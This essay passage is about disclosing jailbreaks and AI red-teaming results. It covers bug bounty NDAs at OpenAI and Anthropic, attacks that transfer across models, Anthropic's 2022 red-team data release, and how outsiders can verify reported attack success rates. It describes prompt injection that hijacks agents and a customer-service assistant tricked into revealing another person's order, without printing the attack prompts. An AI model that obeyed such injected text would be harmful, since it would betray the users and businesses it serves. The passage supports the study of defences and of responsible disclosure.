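An attack on one company's model often works on other companies' models. For instance, Lee and colleagues' attack software wrote varied prompts for one small model, and those prompts also worked on ten others. A developer that receives such a prompt could warn its competitors.

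Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers warn their competitors, though some may do so privately, which would leave few public traces. Eight of the 12 reporting systems, including some run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have a process for sharing or coordinating reports with other organisations. This doesn't show that developers use the process to warn competitors, and the researchers suspect that competition discourages them from doing so.

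Whoever found the flaw therefore has to fill in a different form for each company. With FLARE-AI, a reporter can send one report to several developers at once. Organisations that receive reports also want to know whether the attack is already public, because that affects how urgently they must act. Only Google and CERT, a centre that coordinates repairs of security flaws, ask about this on their forms.

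### What bug bounty terms allow

A bug bounty pays outsiders for finding flaws, and recent bounties for jailbreaks require strict secrecy. In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that could get ChatGPT Agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Participants had to accept a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covering all prompts, responses, findings and communications. OpenAI used the same wording for GPT-5 in August 2025 and again in its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI made the programme permanent, kept the NDA and doubled the reward.

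Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) also requires an NDA. The company pays for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of requests, when they get detailed answers to harmful questions about biology.

The terms are looser for other kinds of flaw. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public programme for problems such as text on a web page that takes control of a user's AI agent. The attack must work at least half the time. The husband's question about the parcel worked on only two of five attempts, so it would fall short of that standard. Anthropic (2026) had a separate policy for ordinary software flaws in its websites and systems until May, when a new programme replaced it.

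| Programme | What it pays for or accepts | Highest reward | What a participant may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological risks | One prompt that gets answers to all the test questions | $50,000 since July 2026 | The NDA covers prompts, responses, findings and communications |
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks about biological threats | $35,000 | That the programme exists and that they took part; anything else needs permission |
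| OpenAI, public safety programme | Hijacked agents, leaks of company information and similar problems, but not jailbreaks | Not given in the announcement | Not given in the announcement |
| Anthropic, software flaws (until May 2026) | Technical flaws in its systems | None listed | The flaw, after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic |

Anthropic's terms are much stricter for jailbreaks than for software flaws. For software flaws, the company wrote that it fully supported researchers' right to publish and asked only to coordinate the timing, although researchers had to wait for its written notice. It also asked them to report any flaw shared by several AI companies to each of those companies, and promised never to restrict such reports. Participants in the jailbreak programme may not disclose any jailbreaks outside it without Anthropic's consent, "even resolved ones". This rule seems to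 prevent a participant from warning OpenAI about an attack that works on both companies' models unless Anthropic agrees.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because a successful submission contains detailed answers about biological weapons, and publishing the test questions would make them less useful for later tests. But neither reason explains why a participant can't describe an attack in general terms after the vulnerability has been fixed. Anthropic may publish the data from its programme whenever it likes, so it can decide which successful attacks the public hears about.

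### The case for publishing

Anthropic was much more open in 2022, when Ganguli and colleagues published their attacks with the models' replies. They explained that other researchers could use the data to build safety classifiers, study what successful attacks look like or develop automated testing. A similar public dataset of about 5,000 conversations had already proved useful. Few research groups could afford to collect so much data themselves, since the crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold.

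The researchers also listed the risks. Someone could train a deliberately harmful model on the data or use the attacks against deployed products. Readers might come across upsetting material or leftover personal information. People could also publicise the nastiest replies, giving Anthropic bad press.

The last of these mainly harms the company. Ganguli and colleagues say that most organisations that test their systems this way have strong incentives to keep the results private, because the transcripts are offensive and can reveal embarrassing or sensitive details. They expect the problem to get worse as more capable systems produce more harmful output. But greater capability also strengthens the safety argument against publishing, because a current model's advice on making a weapon is probably more useful than a 2022 chatbot's.

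The researchers mention GPT-4chan as an example of misuse. One person trained this language model on hateful posts from an internet forum, which shows how easily someone can build a harmful model from public data, without a company's failing cases.

Ganguli and colleagues consulted academics and representatives of three companies that used language models, who generally favoured publication. The researchers still regretted deciding mostly by themselves and wanted a neutral forum for discussing such decisions.

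### Checking claims without spreading attacks

Suppose a developer writes in its system card, the document it publishes about a model and its tests, that only 2% of attacks succeeded. Without transcripts, an outsider can't tell whether the attacks were weak or the judge missed real failures. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for example, people could spot the judges' false alarms only because they had the responses. Feffer and colleagues note that, to prevent misuse, some researchers withhold even the instructions they gave their testers. A success rate is hard to interpret without those instructions.

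Publication can also pressure a company to act. Longpre and colleagues cite research finding that disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up companies' repairs of ordinary software. Anthropic made a similar point when it published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Security specialists have long believed that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to fix.

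That argument is weaker for jailbreaks. When someone publishes a flaw in ordinary software, the people who run the software can often install an update or switch off the faulty part. When a model runs on the developer's computers, usually only the developer can repair the model, while anyone with an account can try the attack. Companies that build products on the model can add their own filters, but these may not catch every variation of the attack.

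One of the four measures in Anthropic's scale for rating jailbreaks is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score on this measure, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. A jailbreak's rating could therefore rise when someone posts it online, even though the model hasn't changed. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but a low rating doesn't prove that the weakness is minor, since an attacker might discover it independently. The scale also allows a higher rating when a jailbreak can't be fixed quickly.

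Waiting for a repair before publishing avoids some of the danger, but it works less well when the repair is further training. The retrained model may refuse the published prompt but still comply with a variation of it, and other companies' models may comply with the original. In these cases, it's safer to give an independent auditor the full text and let her publish her own count of the real failures.

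The retailer's identity check is a more complete repair. Once the engineers have confirmed that the lookup blocks every request for someone else's order, the retailer could publish the attack prompt with an invented order number, because the prompt no longer works on its assistant. If other shops bought the same order tool, the retailer should warn the tool's maker and give those shops time to add the check before publishing.
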